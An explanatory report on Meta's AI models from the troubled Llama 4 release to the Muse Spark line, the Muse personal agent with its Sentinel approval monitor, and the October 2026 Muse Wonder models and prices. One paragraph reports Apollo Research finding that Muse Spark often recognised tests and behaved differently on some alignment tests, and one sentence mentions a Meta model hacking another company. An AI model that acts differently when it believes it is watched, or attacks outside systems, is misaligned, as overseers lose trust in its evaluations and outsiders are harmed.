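# Meta's Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full AI models

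## Llama 4 and the rebuilding of Meta's AI work in 2025

Meta released the AI models Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full on 12 October 2026. It calls them its most capable models to date and says they can compete with the best from OpenAI and Anthropic. In *Meta unveils new frontier-class AI models to compete with OpenAI, Anthropic*, Fried (2026) called them an important test of Meta's spending on researchers and computing power, after its previous flagship models, Llama 4, had gone badly in 2025.

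### Basic concepts

Models of this kind are large language models, programs trained on enormous amounts of text, and often images, to predict what comes next. Further training turns them into assistants. Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that store what it has learned. Some developers release "open-weight" models, publishing these numbers so that anyone can download and run the model. Others keep the model on their own servers and sell access through an API, an interface that lets other people's software send requests to the model.

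Models process and generate text in units called tokens, which are often pieces of words, and developers usually charge by the token. The context window is the largest number of tokens that a model can take into account at once. The user's request, any documents and the model's output so far must all fit within it. If they don't, the surrounding software must drop or summarise something.

Many current models write out intermediate working before they answer. The reasoning effort setting, which goes up to "max", controls how much of this working a model does. More effort tends to help on hard problems, but it takes longer and costs more, so a test score is hard to interpret without knowing the effort setting.

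An agent is an AI system that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps, whereas a chatbot only answers. The model proposes an action, such as opening a file or searching the web, then the software around it performs the action and adds the result to the context window, and the loop repeats. *Introducing Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full*, Meta's announcement for the general public, includes an insurance claim among its examples. An early mistake in such a task can spoil every later step, so persistence and memory matter more for agents than for chatbots.

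Developers compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with scoring rules. During a test, the model runs in a harness, the software that gives it prompts, tools and time limits. Two testers can run the same model on the same benchmark and get different scores because their harnesses differ.

A frontier model is among the most capable in existence at the time, a standard that changes quickly. In April 2025, Meta measured its models against OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.5. Eighteen months later, the comparison was with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5, as Nusca (2026) reported in *What Muse Wonder and frontier AI means for Meta*.

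### The Llama 4 release

Meta had built its reputation in AI on Llama, a series of open-weight models. When the company reported its quarterly results in January 2025, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that Llama 3 was supposed to make open models competitive with closed ones, and that "our goal for Llama 4 is to lead" (quoted in Willison, 2025). He added that Meta's reasoning models were "looking good too".

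On 5 April 2025 Meta released two models and previewed a third. The figures below come from Meta's announcement that day, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), except for Maverick's context window, which comes from Lockwood's notes on the model family.

| Model | Active parameters | Total parameters | Context window | Status in April 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scout | 17 billion | 109 billion | 10 million tokens | Weights available to download |
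| Maverick | 17 billion | 400 billion | 1 million tokens | Weights available to download |
| Behemoth | 288 billion | nearly 2 trillion | not announced | Still in training |

The gap between active and total parameters comes from a design called mixture of experts. Maverick's expert layers contain 128 specialised blocks and one shared block, and each token passes through the shared block and one of the 128. The computer must store all 400 billion parameters but uses only about 4% of them for each token, so the model is cheaper to run than its size suggests.

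Behemoth was central to Meta's plan. Meta used it as a "teacher", training Maverick to imitate its outputs. Meta's boldest claim was that Behemoth beat GPT-4.5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro on several science and mathematics benchmarks, but this depended heavily on the choice of rivals. Meta called Behemoth state of the art among "non-reasoning models", and the article *Llama’s Mixture of Vision-Language Experts* pointed out that it trailed OpenAI's o1, DeepSeek-R1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, all of which reason before they answer. Meta released no reasoning model that day, although Zuckerberg had spoken of several in January.

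Meta also promoted Scout's context window of 10 million tokens. It had trained Scout with a context length of 256,000 tokens and relied on the model's design to generalise to inputs about forty times longer. As evidence, Meta offered a test of whether the model could find a fact planted in a long text and a measure of how well it predicted very long stretches of code. Neither shows that a model can reason over what it has read. The Decoder (2025) reported that the Llama 4 models did well on standard tests but struggled with long-context tasks.

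Many developers were unimpressed. VentureBeat described a "torrent of criticism", including accusations that Meta had trained the models on the test questions. Ahmad Al-Dahle, then Meta's head of generative AI, called that "simply not true". He attributed the uneven quality to Meta releasing the models as soon as they were ready, when the companies hosting them still needed several days to get their versions working properly. This is a reasonable explanation for a model performing well on one service and badly on another, but it does not address the most damaging complaint, which concerned a model the public could not download.

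### The leaderboard dispute

Chatbot Arena, run by LMArena, was at the time the most influential public ranking of language models. Visitors type a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into ratings similar to those used in chess. A model that leads another by *d* points should win a share of 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)) of their contests, or about 64% for a 100-point lead.

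Meta's announcement gave Maverick a rating of 1417, which placed it second behind Gemini 2.5 Pro. The rating was for what Meta called an "experimental chat version", and readers soon noticed that this was a different model from the Maverick they could download. LMArena then published more than 2,000 of the head-to-head contests. According to The Decoder, the experimental model consistently gave longer, more heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons.

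In a statement that Willison (2025) reprinted on 8 April, LMArena said that Meta's reading of its rules "did not match what we expect" from developers, and that Meta should have said plainly that it had customised this version to appeal to human voters. LMArena changed its rules and added the public version of Maverick to the ranking. It ranked below GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, most of which had been out for some time, according to Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*. A user's post quoted in the article put it in 32nd place.

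Meta's announcement included the word "experimental", and the score came from real voters who preferred the customised model. But the announcement used the rating as evidence of Maverick's performance for its cost, and the version of Maverick that readers could download was different from the one rated.

A few weeks later, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) showed that the problem went beyond one mislabelled entry. The study covered about two million contests between 243 models and found that the Arena let a few large companies test many versions privately and publish only the scores they liked. The researchers counted 27 private models from Meta in a single month before the Llama 4 release.

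Publishing only the highest-rated of many versions inflates a company's ranking. Suppose it submits 27 equally good versions. Because votes are noisy, the measured ratings scatter around the true one, and the highest will on average be about two standard errors above it by luck. If the versions differ, the winner is the one that best suits the taste of Arena voters, which may have little to do with how well it does other work. Singh and colleagues also found that models can be trained to suit that taste. When they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on a test built from Arena-style prompts rose from 23.5% to 49.9%.

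Most of the paper's authors disclose that they worked at Cohere, which competes with Meta and had its own models on the leaderboard. The count of 27 versions also does not show how much of the 1417 score came from picking the best version and how much from deliberate tuning. Still, the mechanism the paper describes is sound regardless of where its authors worked, and Google, OpenAI and Amazon had also benefited from private testing.

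Meta never released Behemoth, its planned flagship. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2025 that Meta had postponed the model, and Lockwood writes in his notes that Meta abandoned it because of poor performance. As far as he can tell, the whole Llama 4 family was "a failure". Meta had promised to lead, but it ended up with two mid-sized open models and a public correction from the leading leaderboard.

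### Scale AI and Meta Superintelligence Labs

Meta responded by bringing in new leadership. In June 2025 it invested about $14.3 billion in Scale AI, a San Francisco company that supplies AI developers with training data that people have labelled or written. The deal gave Meta a 49% non-voting stake and valued Scale at about $29 billion. As part of it, Scale's co-founder and chief executive, Alexandr Wang, then 28, moved to Meta with a few colleagues. Wang seemed an odd choice because he had built a very successful data business but had never run a laboratory that trained frontier models.

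On 30 June Zuckerberg told staff in a memo that Meta's AI teams would join a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs, with Wang as the company's chief AI officer. Nat Friedman, a former chief executive of the software platform GitHub, would lead AI products and applied research alongside him. The memo also named eleven new recruits, most of them from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. One of them, Shengjia Zhao, had helped create ChatGPT at OpenAI and became the division's chief scientist in July.

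Meta's pay offers also made news. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in June that Meta had offered his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, told employees that Altman was exaggerating, that only a small number of senior posts carried offers on that scale, and that the sums were not simple signing bonuses. In both accounts, Meta offered a few people extraordinary amounts.

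In August 2025 Wang divided the new organisation into four groups: a small team called TBD Lab to build the largest models, the older research laboratory FAIR, a product group and an infrastructure group. In October Meta cut about 600 jobs from FAIR, product and infrastructure, but none from TBD Lab. Wang told staff that a smaller organisation would need fewer conversations to reach a decision. Meta was fairly clearly moving money and authority towards a small group of recent hires whose job was to train the next large model.

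Meta began a "ground-up overhaul" of its AI work fourteen months before releasing Muse Wonder, according to its technical announcement, *Muse Wonder* (2026). That means August 2025, two months after the Scale deal and the same month as Wang's reorganisation, though Meta does not tie the date to a particular event.

Meta says it rebuilt its "stack" "from first principles". The word usually covers everything behind a model, from data and training software to hardware. In its announcement for the general public, Meta uses the looser phrase "rebuilding our foundations". It credits the gains to work on pretraining, the first and largest phase, in which a model learns from raw data, and on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that scored well. It trained both new models at Prometheus, a gigawatt-scale data centre. The rebuilt division's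 first models were the Muse Spark line of April 2026.

Meta's claims of an overhaul warrant caution because it had made similar ones before. In April 2025 it said that training Behemoth had required it to "completely overhaul and revamp the recipe", and it claimed a roughly tenfold gain in training efficiency from new infrastructure for reinforcement learning, but Behemoth still failed. Meta's changes to its staff and structure in 2025 are documented, but its claims about improved engineering can only be tested against the resulting models.

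### "Personal superintelligence"

The new division's name refers to an aim that Zuckerberg set out on 30 July 2025 in a short letter, *Personal Superintelligence*. Superintelligence usually means AI that far exceeds human ability. Zuckerberg wrote that it was "now in sight", but most of the letter is about who should have it and for what. He envisaged everyone having a system that knows them deeply, understands their goals and helps them to reach them, such as making something, having an adventure or being a better friend. He expected glasses that see and hear what the wearer does to become people's main computing devices. He said that others in the industry, by contrast, want to direct superintelligence centrally towards automating all valuable work, after which humanity would live "on a dole of its output". He also warned that Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to open-source,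 an early sign of its later retreat from open weights.

The letter had little detail about products. In *Mark Zuckerberg is pouring billions of dollars into AI ‘superintelligence’*, Goldman (2025) asked why Meta's pitch for such an expensive project was so underwhelming. Zuckerberg made a much fuller pitch in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone* on 10 August 2026. He described personal superintelligence as an agent that works around the clock on a person's health, career, finances, home and hobbies. He wrote that his own agent plans recipes for him to bake with his daughter and orders the ingredients. Billions of people would get free versions, and those who wanted more computing power would bid for it in an auction.

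In the 2026 essay, Zuckerberg also defends the idea on safety grounds. He holds that no single superintelligence could be benevolent to everyone, because people's values conflict and any one system would have to favour some over others. He proposes a balance of power instead. He argues that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person would win cases they deserved to lose, but if everyone had one, courts would be fairer than they are now. Similarly, he argues that wide access would let computer security defenders find and repair weaknesses everywhere.

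The lawyer example works because a trial has a judge and two sides with equal standing. It applies less well to attacks in which defenders have to stop every attempt because one success does great harm, and Zuckerberg himself calls for "additional humility" about biological and chemical risks. Spreading access to AI also does not necessarily spread control of it. If a billion people had agents that ran on Meta's servers, each would have a capable assistant, but Meta would still decide what the assistants could do. Chan and Ortutay (2026) reported in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* that the essay appeared, awkwardly, days after one of Meta's own models had hacked another company.

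## From Muse Spark to the Muse agent, April to September 2026

Meta Superintelligence Labs released its first model, Muse Spark, on 8 April 2026, a year and three days after Llama 4. Over the next five months Meta updated the model three times, built a coding agent around it and then used it to run Muse, a consumer app that carries out errands.

### Muse Spark

Muse Spark takes in images as well as text and reasons before it answers. Meta put it straight into Meta AI, the assistant in its apps. For larger requests, the assistant could start several subagents, each working on one part of the job. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) gives the example of planning a family trip to Florida, with one subagent drafting the itinerary, another comparing Orlando with the Keys, and a third looking for children's activities. In May, Meta added the model to voice conversations and began to bring it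 to WhatsApp, Instagram, Facebook and its smart glasses.

Unlike Llama, Muse Spark was closed. Meta gave API access only to selected partners, though it hoped to open-source later versions. According to *Life After Llama*, the change worried developers, many of whom had built projects on Llama.

Meta's claims were more modest than a year earlier. It called the model "small and fast by design" and admitted "performance gaps" in coding and in long agent tasks. Quartz (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that an unnamed Meta executive also conceded that the model trailed products from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in some abilities. The gaps in coding and long tasks were a problem for Meta because its plans depended on agents.

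### The scaling ladder

Meta described Muse Spark as the first step on its "scaling ladder", in which each generation is supposed to validate the last "before we go bigger". Training a very large model is slow and expensive, and a flaw in the method may show up only near the end, as Meta had found with Behemoth. With a scaling ladder, the developer first trains a smaller model and measures how performance improves with more computation. If the gains match the prediction, it trains a larger model with the same method and checks again.

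The predictions come from scaling laws. A model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text, usually falls smoothly as training computation *C* grows. A common formula is *L*(*C*) = *E* + *A*·*C*^(−*α*), where *E* is the lowest loss the method can reach and *A* and *α* determine how quickly the loss approaches it. Researchers train a series of small models, fit the curve to their losses and extend it to larger models. They can also compare two training methods by calculating how much computation each needs to reach the same performance.

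Meta's engineers made this comparison for pretraining. In a longer technical post with the same title, *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026), Meta reports that the new method needs less than a tenth of the computation Llama 4 Maverick did to reach the same capabilities. Meta credits changes to the model's architecture, optimisation and choice of data.

A tenfold efficiency gain is large, but Maverick was an easy model to beat. Meta adds that Muse Spark is much more efficient than the leading base models "available for comparison", which presumably leaves out closed rivals whose developers do not publish the necessary figures. Outsiders could not check the claim, because even in July, when Meta released the next version, it had not disclosed the parameter count, architecture, training data or methods, according to *Meta Sparks A Price War*.

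Meta tracked two success rates for reinforcement learning. Pass@1 is the chance that a single attempt succeeds, and pass@16 is the chance that at least one of sixteen attempts does. If attempts were independent and each succeeded with probability *p*, pass@16 would be 1 − (1 − *p*)^16, so a model that succeeded 10% of the time would solve about 81% of problems within sixteen tries. Both rates matter because training can make a model repeat one favoured approach, which raises pass@1 but leaves the model unable to solve problems that need a different approach.

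Meta reports that both rates grew "log-linearly" on the training problems, meaning that each doubling of training steps added roughly the same amount. On this trend, each further gain of the same size takes about twice as many steps as the one before. Accuracy also rose smoothly on problems that the model had not seen in training. A ladder depends on such predictable gains, but Meta's results cover only the range it tested.

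The third part of the method concerns computation at answer time. During training, Meta rewarded correct answers but penalized long reasoning. On some tests, including the mathematics competition AIME, the model first improved by reasoning for longer. The penalty then led it to solve the same problems with far fewer tokens, which Meta calls "thought compression". After that, its answers grew longer again and its scores rose further. Shorter reasoning saves a lot of money for a company that wants to serve billions of people.

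Meta also ran several agents on a problem in parallel, which uses more computation than running one agent but takes about as long. In this "Contemplating mode", Muse Spark scored 58% on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult expert questions, and 38% on FrontierScience Research.

Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, examined a nearly finished version and found the highest rate of "evaluation awareness" it had observed. The model often identified a scenario as a test and reasoned that it should therefore behave honestly, which complicates the results of the behavioural tests. In a follow-up, Meta found early signs that this awareness changed the model's behaviour on a small subset of alignment tests. Meta judged that the problem did not justify delaying the release, since none of those tests concerned hazardous capabilities.

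### Muse Spark 1.1, Muse Spark 1.2 and Muse Code

Muse Spark 1.1 followed on 9 July. It was the first Spark model with an API open to developers in general, although access was initially limited to the United States and required joining a waitlist. Meta claimed that the model was better at using tools and computers, and Zuckerberg stressed its "very low cost". Weiss (2026) noted in *Meta releases latest update of AI model Muse Spark* that Meta compared 1.1 with Google's latest Gemini but with older models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Muse Spark 1.1 ranked below both companies' flagship models on one public coding leaderboard.

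On 5 August Meta turned to coding, the weakness it had admitted in April. It released Muse Spark 1.2 and a test version of Muse Code, which competes with Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Muse Code runs in a terminal, a text window for typing commands. The user describes a change, and the agent plans it, edits the files and checks that the result works.

Muse Code keeps a set of specialised background agents active for the whole session, IT-Online reported. They carry out next steps alongside the main agent and choose when to report back to it. Many coding agents instead start a new subagent for each subtask, which then has to read the same files again. Muse Code's approach should save time on large projects because its agents can reuse what they have already read.

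Meta trained the model and the harness together. Meta said, in a passage quoted by Willison (2026) in *Introducing Muse Code and Muse Spark 1.2*, that the training included "rejection sampled harness trajectories". In this technique, developers record many of the model's attempts at tasks in the harness, discard the poor ones and train the model on the rest. Meta also trained the model to work with subagents and with compaction, which shortens the record of earlier work when the context window fills up. Meta wanted the model to perform best in Muse Code, so developers may see weaker results in other software.

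In Meta's tests, Muse Spark 1.2 scored 82.9% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which sets tasks in a terminal, up from 76.2% for Muse Spark 1.1. On DeepSWE v1.1, a test of long coding tasks, the score rose from 53.0% to 59.3% (van Weelie, 2026, *Meta releases Muse Spark 1.2 and Muse Code*).

Meta charged developers $1.25 per million input tokens and $4.25 per million output tokens, or $0.10 and $0.20 if they let Meta use their data to improve its products. A job with ten million input tokens and one million output tokens would cost $16.75 at the standard price and $1.20 at the lower "contributor" price, ignoring discounts for repeated input. Meta evidently values records of real programming work very highly. Wang said that by September a "meaningful double digit" percentage of coders had chosen the cheaper option.

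Meta also partly returned to open weights. On 10 August it released Muse Glimmer, an open-weight model with 30 billion parameters, and promised to open the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 within weeks, according to Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026). On 15 October it released a larger model, about twice the size of Maverick. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) lists 816 billion parameters, 42 billion of them active for each token.

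### Muse Spark 1.3

Meta released Muse Spark 1.3 on 2 September, at the same price as 1.2. According to SiliconANGLE, Wang said it needed about 25% fewer tokens for the same work and would ask for confirmation before taking any irreversible action. It could also handle several workflows in one session. The version with "max" reasoning was not yet generally available because Meta wanted to do more safety testing.

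The table gives selected results from Meta's developer page *Muse Spark 1.3*. All figures are percentages except those for GDPVal-AA, which are ratings.

| Test | Muse Spark 1.2 (xhigh) | Muse Spark 1.3 (max) | GPT-5.6 Sol (max) | Claude Opus 5 (max) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPVal-AA v2 (knowledge work) | 1615 | 1754 | 1710 | 1824 |
| JobBench (professional tool use) | 61.6 | 64.9 | 45.4 | 65.7 |
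| AutomationBench (business workflows) | 38.2 | 49.6 | 46.7 | 50.3 |
| DeepSWE v1.1 (long coding tasks) | 55.0 | 75.4 | 73.0 | 74.0 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (terminal tasks) | 82.9 | 88.8 | 88.8 | 86.7 |
| MRCR, 256,000–512,000 tokens | 66.3 | 98.5 | 91.5 | not given |
| MRCR, 512,000–1 million tokens | 55.5 | 98.1 | 73.8 | not given |

The biggest jump is in finding information in very long inputs, from 55.5 to 98.1. In the test, MRCR, a long conversation contains several nearly identical requests, and the model must reproduce the reply to one of them. Both scores cover inputs from about half a million to a million tokens, so they do not show performance at the full million alone. Version 1.3 also ran at max effort and 1.2 at a lower setting, xhigh, and the page has no comparison at equal effort. Some of the gain may therefore come from extra computation, and most developers could not use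 max effort on the day of release. Still, GPT-5.6 Sol also ran at max and scored 24 points lower, so effort alone is unlikely to explain the result. Like the planted-fact test for Llama 4 Scout, MRCR measures retrieval more than reasoning.

In coding, 1.3 matched or beat both rivals on every test Meta listed, but it was slightly behind one or the other on most of the agent tests. The size of the coding gain over 1.2 is less certain, because Meta reported 1.2's DeepSWE score as 59.3 in August and 55.0 in September. The gain is about 16 points from the August score and 20 from the September score. Meta's comparison also omits Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic had just released. Fable 5.1 was one of two models ahead of 1.3 in an independent ranking that week.

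### How the Muse agent works

Meta launched Muse on 8 September in the United States, on iPhones, Android phones and the web. Users can also message it through WhatsApp. Most functions are free, with subscriptions at $20 and $100 a month for heavier use, and the app has no advertising. It ran on Muse Spark at launch.

A new user names the agent and chooses how it communicates, then decides which services to connect and what Muse may do in each. For example, a user can let Muse only read email, or also send it. Permissions can cover a single task or transaction, or expire after a set time, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). Social Media Today reported that Muse also connects to the user's Facebook and Instagram profiles for context.

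Each user's agent runs on its own virtual machine, a software-defined computer in Meta's data centres that is isolated from the others. The machine holds the user's data and has a browser that the user can watch. If someone asks Muse to book a trip, it draws up a plan, opens the browser, compares options and fills in forms. It keeps working after the user closes the app and contacts the user when something changes or when it needs approval.

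Muse must propose each action on the internet to Sentinel, a separate agent on the same machine, which allows the action, blocks it or asks the user. Sending an email or making a purchase normally requires the user's consent. If the user agrees to a purchase, the payment service Link can create a single-use card number to keep the real card details hidden. Saved passwords are stored separately, and Muse can use them without seeing them. The user can read a log of everything Muse has done and plans to do.

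Muse also keeps facts from earlier conversations, and users can tell it to forget particular ones. It makes suggestions without being asked. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) gives the example of turning a recipe video the user saved on Instagram into a shopping list.

The difficult part of this design is deciding how often to ask for approval. Meta's executives told Axios that people who must approve every small step start approving without reading. Muse therefore carries on with low-risk tasks that the user has already authorised and stops to ask about sensitive ones. That seems right to me, but it depends heavily on Sentinel's ability to tell the two apart. Other companies can also refuse to deal with agents. The restaurant booking service Resy has said it will delete the accounts of people who use agents.

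### Early demand and the missing frontier model

Muse started slowly, with about 83,000 iPhone downloads in the United States by 11 September, according to *Meta’s Muse AI assistant tops 83,000 US iOS downloads after launch* (Sunil, 2026). By 22 September it was the most popular free app in Apple's store, ahead of ChatGPT. The research firm Sensor Tower then estimated 5 million downloads in the first 22 days, a pace that only 23 apps had ever matched, according to *Meta’s Muse app surpasses 5M downloads and 3M weekly users* (Hutchinson, 2026).

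Hutchinson took a separate report of 3 million weekly users as a sign that people were staying. This is weak evidence, because many weekly users in a month of such rapid growth would have been new to the app. Sensor Tower later put seven-day retention in the United States at 30%. Meta also devoted an estimated 23% of its September advertising spending to the app, according to EconoTimes' *Meta’s Muse Reaches Estimated 10.2 Million U.S. Downloads* (2026).

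The models had also improved quickly, but Meta still did not present any of them as a frontier model. The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model* had used the term in April, while Meta's own launch posts compared Muse Spark with other companies' frontier models. In September, Wang likewise said in Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues* (2026) that Muse Spark 1.3 was "very competitive with frontier models" and that Meta had more powerful models in development.

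## The October 2026 release: two models, their access and their prices

Meta released Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full, developed under the codename Watermelon, on 12 October, less than six weeks after Muse Spark 1.3. Zuckerberg called Muse Wonder "our first frontier model" when he announced the company's quarterly results on 21 October, as Veiga (2026) reported in *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates*. In its technical announcement, Meta describes the two models together as the next step on its scaling ladder.

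### Specifications

Both models accept text, images, video and audio but output only text, according to Riley (2026) in *Meta releases Muse Wonder AI models*. They can still produce visuals by writing code. In one of Meta's demonstrations, Muse Wonder builds a playable 3D kitchen game from pictures the user supplies.

Muse Wonder's context window holds 1,048,576 tokens (very roughly 780,000 English words), the same as Muse Spark 1.3's. *Muse Wonder API Pricing & Speed* (2026), from the price tracker ModelIndex, lists a maximum output of 943,718 tokens, or 90% of the window. A reply of that length would leave room for only about 105,000 tokens of input. It also lists support for PDF files, outside tools and structured output (answers in a fixed format that other software can read).

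Meta trained both models at Prometheus. *Inside Prometheus* (Lee, Bayani and colleagues, 2026) presents the site as the infrastructure that made the Muse models possible. "Gigawatt-scale" refers to the site's electrical power capacity, and a gigawatt is about what a large nuclear reactor produces. The computation used to train each model also depends on how many of the site's chips the training run used and for how long.

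Meta did not disclose the size or architecture of either model, though it had published both for Llama 4 and gave the parameter counts of Muse Spark Open three days after this release. Without these details, outsiders can't easily judge the scaling ladder. Much of Muse Wonder Full's improvement could come from size alone if it had, say, ten times as many parameters as Muse Spark 1.3, but Meta's training methods must have improved a lot if the two were about equally large. Meta hints at a large model when it discusses "big model smell", slang for the breadth of ability that users associate with size.

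### How the two models differ

Zuckerberg presents Muse Wonder as the fast model and Muse Wonder Full as the full version. Muse Wonder Full is a separate model, though its name can be mistaken for a setting. Setting Muse Wonder's reasoning effort to "max" does not select Muse Wonder Full.

LiteLLM, whose software gives developers one interface to many companies' models, reported in *Day 0 support* that developers could set Muse Spark 1.3's effort level to minimal, low, medium, high or xhigh. The same names appear with the new models. Riley reports that Meta ran most of its launch tests at max, but ran Muse Wonder Full at xhigh on one long software test.

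A plot in Meta's announcement helps separate the effect of effort from that of changing the model. Meta ran Muse Spark 1.3 and Muse Wonder Full at several effort levels. For each level, it plotted the average score on tasks like those it had targeted in the later stages of training against the average on tasks it had not targeted. More effort raised both scores for both models. But at equal scores on the targeted tasks, Muse Wonder Full did better on the untargeted ones, so extra effort did not give Muse Spark 1.3 the newer model's breadth.

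The plot leaves out Muse Wonder, so it doesn't show how far that model falls short of Muse Wonder Full. The gap probably varies with the task. On Meta's in-house memory test the two were effectively tied, with Muse Wonder scoring 85.6 and Muse Wonder Full 85.5. A developer who mainly needs a model to recall earlier conversations may lose little by using the cheaper one.

### Who can use which model

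Developers can use Muse Wonder through Meta's API, where they pay by the token, or through Muse Code. Muse Wonder Full has no price per token and comes only with the two most expensive Muse Code plans. The table gives the terms as of mid-October, compiled by Le Recul, a French site that reviews AI products.

| Product or plan | Price | Models | Usage allowance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta Model API | $4 per million input tokens, $0.20 cached, $20 output | Muse Wonder | Pay by use |
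| Muse Code Everyday | $5 a month | Muse Spark, Muse Wonder | Basic |
| Muse Code High | $15 a month | Muse Spark, Muse Wonder | 5 times basic |
| Muse Code Power | $50 a month | Adds Muse Wonder Full | 20 times basic |
| Muse Code Maximum | $200 a month | Includes Muse Wonder Full | 80 times basic |
| Muse app | Free, $20 or $100 a month | Muse Wonder "soon", subscribers first | Depends on plan |

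The Power and Maximum plans both work out at $2.50 for each amount of usage equal to the basic allowance, compared with $3 on the High plan and $5 on the Everyday plan. Someone who only wants to try Muse Wonder Full therefore does not get a lower unit price by paying $200. The allowances are stated as multiples of one another, so a subscriber cannot tell from them how many tokens a plan includes or whether it is cheaper than the API for a given job.

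A subscription to the Muse app does not include Muse Code. In its guide *Meta Muse Wonder* (2026), the AI newsletter and training company The Rundown warns that one purchase may not cover every product called Muse. It adds that a Muse Code subscription comes with its own login credential, and that work done with any other API key is billed separately on a pay-as-you-go basis. The plans and their benefits can vary by region. By default, the plans let Meta use subscribers' work for training.

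Before the October release, Meta's developer site described Muse Code and the Model API, then running Muse Spark, as a "public preview". Companies usually use that label for services whose limits, prices or behaviour may still change.

### Token prices

Muse Wonder is much more expensive than Meta's earlier models, costing 3.2 times as much as Muse Spark 1.3 for input and 4.7 times as much for output. In July, Wang called the price of Muse Spark 1.1 "very aggressive and attractive", Quartz reported.

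Meta stopped undercutting its main rivals with this price. SnipVote's *Meta releases its first frontier model, Muse Wonder* (2026), an AI-written summary of a TechCrunch report, puts Muse Wonder's price in line with those of Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, OpenAI's cheaper alternative to GPT-6 Astra. An AI-written summary is weak evidence for an exact comparison, but it is plausible that the prices are similar. Meta had tried to win developers with low prices while its models were behind, and it raised the price once it thought it had caught up.

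The price of cached input is especially important for agents. At every step, an agent's software sends the model the whole record of the task so far, with the newest results at the end, so most of the text is the same as in the previous step. The provider can save its intermediate calculations for the repeated text and reuse them, which is called prompt caching, and it charges less for those tokens. Cached input costs 5% of the normal input price on Muse Wonder and 12% on Muse Spark 1.3.

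With token counts in millions, the price of a run on Muse Wonder in dollars is

4 × new input + 0.20 × cached input + 20 × output.

A run with 0.5 million new input tokens, 1.5 million cached tokens and 0.1 million output tokens costs $2.00 + $0.30 + $2.00 = $4.30. Without caching, the full rate would apply to all two million input tokens, and the run would cost $10.00.

These numbers would fit an agent that takes seven steps and adds about 71,000 tokens at each. An agent that adds *d* tokens at each of *k* steps sends *dk* new tokens and resends *dk*(*k* − 1)/2 old ones. New input therefore grows in proportion to the number of steps, while repeated input grows roughly with the square of that number. If the same half-million tokens arrived over 50 steps of 10,000 each, the agent would resend 12.25 million tokens, and the run would cost $6.45 with perfect caching and $53.00 with none.

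The last two columns of this table apply the October prices to both runs, each with 0.1 million output tokens and perfect caching. The Muse Spark rates, including the discounted "contributor" rate, come from Meta's price list.

| Model | New input | Cached input | Output | 7-step run | 50-step run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.3 contributor | $0.10 | $0.002 | $0.20 | $0.07 | $0.09 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | $1.25 | $0.15 | $4.25 | $1.28 | $2.89 |
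| Muse Wonder | $4.00 | $0.20 | $20.00 | $4.30 | $6.45 |

Muse Wonder costs 3.4 times as much as standard Muse Spark 1.3 for the short run but only 2.2 times as much for the long one, because the two models' cached prices are close. The premium is smallest for the long agent tasks that Meta built the model for. Real runs will save less from caching, because caches expire and a change near the start of the text, such as compacting a full context window, makes the stored calculations useless.

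Reasoning effort can also greatly change the cost. LiteLLM notes that Muse Spark 1.3's reasoning tokens count as output, the most expensive kind of token. If Muse Wonder's do too, and a higher effort setting tripled the output in the seven-step example to 0.3 million tokens, the cost would rise from $4.30 to $8.30. Web searches add little: ModelIndex lists them at $0.003 each.

Models use different numbers of tokens for the same work, so list prices alone are not enough to determine which company's model is cheapest for a job. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, measures the cost per task.

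### Keeping Muse Wonder Full off the API

Meta gave no reason in its press release for limiting Muse Wonder Full to Muse Code subscribers. One plausible reason is computing capacity, since monthly plans with fixed allowances let Meta cap demand if the model is expensive to run. The restriction also gives programmers a reason to choose Muse Code over Claude Code or Codex. Both may have influenced the decision, but Meta has published nothing that shows how much either mattered.

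Most of the scores Meta promoted at launch are for Muse Wonder Full, and outsiders cannot reproduce them through the API. An API provides direct access to a model, so a tester can choose the harness, run hundreds of tasks at once and count the tokens. Muse Code comes with its own instructions, tools and usage limits, so tests run through it measure the model and Muse Code together.

Testing Muse Wonder Full through Muse Code may be acceptable for programming, since people already use the model that way. It is a bigger problem for the law, finance and health tests that Meta reported, because a coding agent's instructions and tools are an odd setting for them. A subscriber could still run tests through Muse Code's "headless" mode, in which a script sends prompts without a person typing them. The Rundown used this mode to try Muse Wonder. Artificial Analysis also scored both models within days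 of the release. Independent testing of Muse Wonder Full is therefore possible, but far fewer people can choose how they test it.

The release somewhat resembles the Llama 4 dispute, in which Meta promoted the rating of a Maverick version that nobody could download. Meta behaved better this time by giving the two models different names, publishing scores for both and selling access to the stronger one. But a developer who builds a legal service on Meta's API will be using Muse Wonder, so the relevant legal benchmark score is that model's, not Muse Wonder Full's.

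### The rollout to the Muse app

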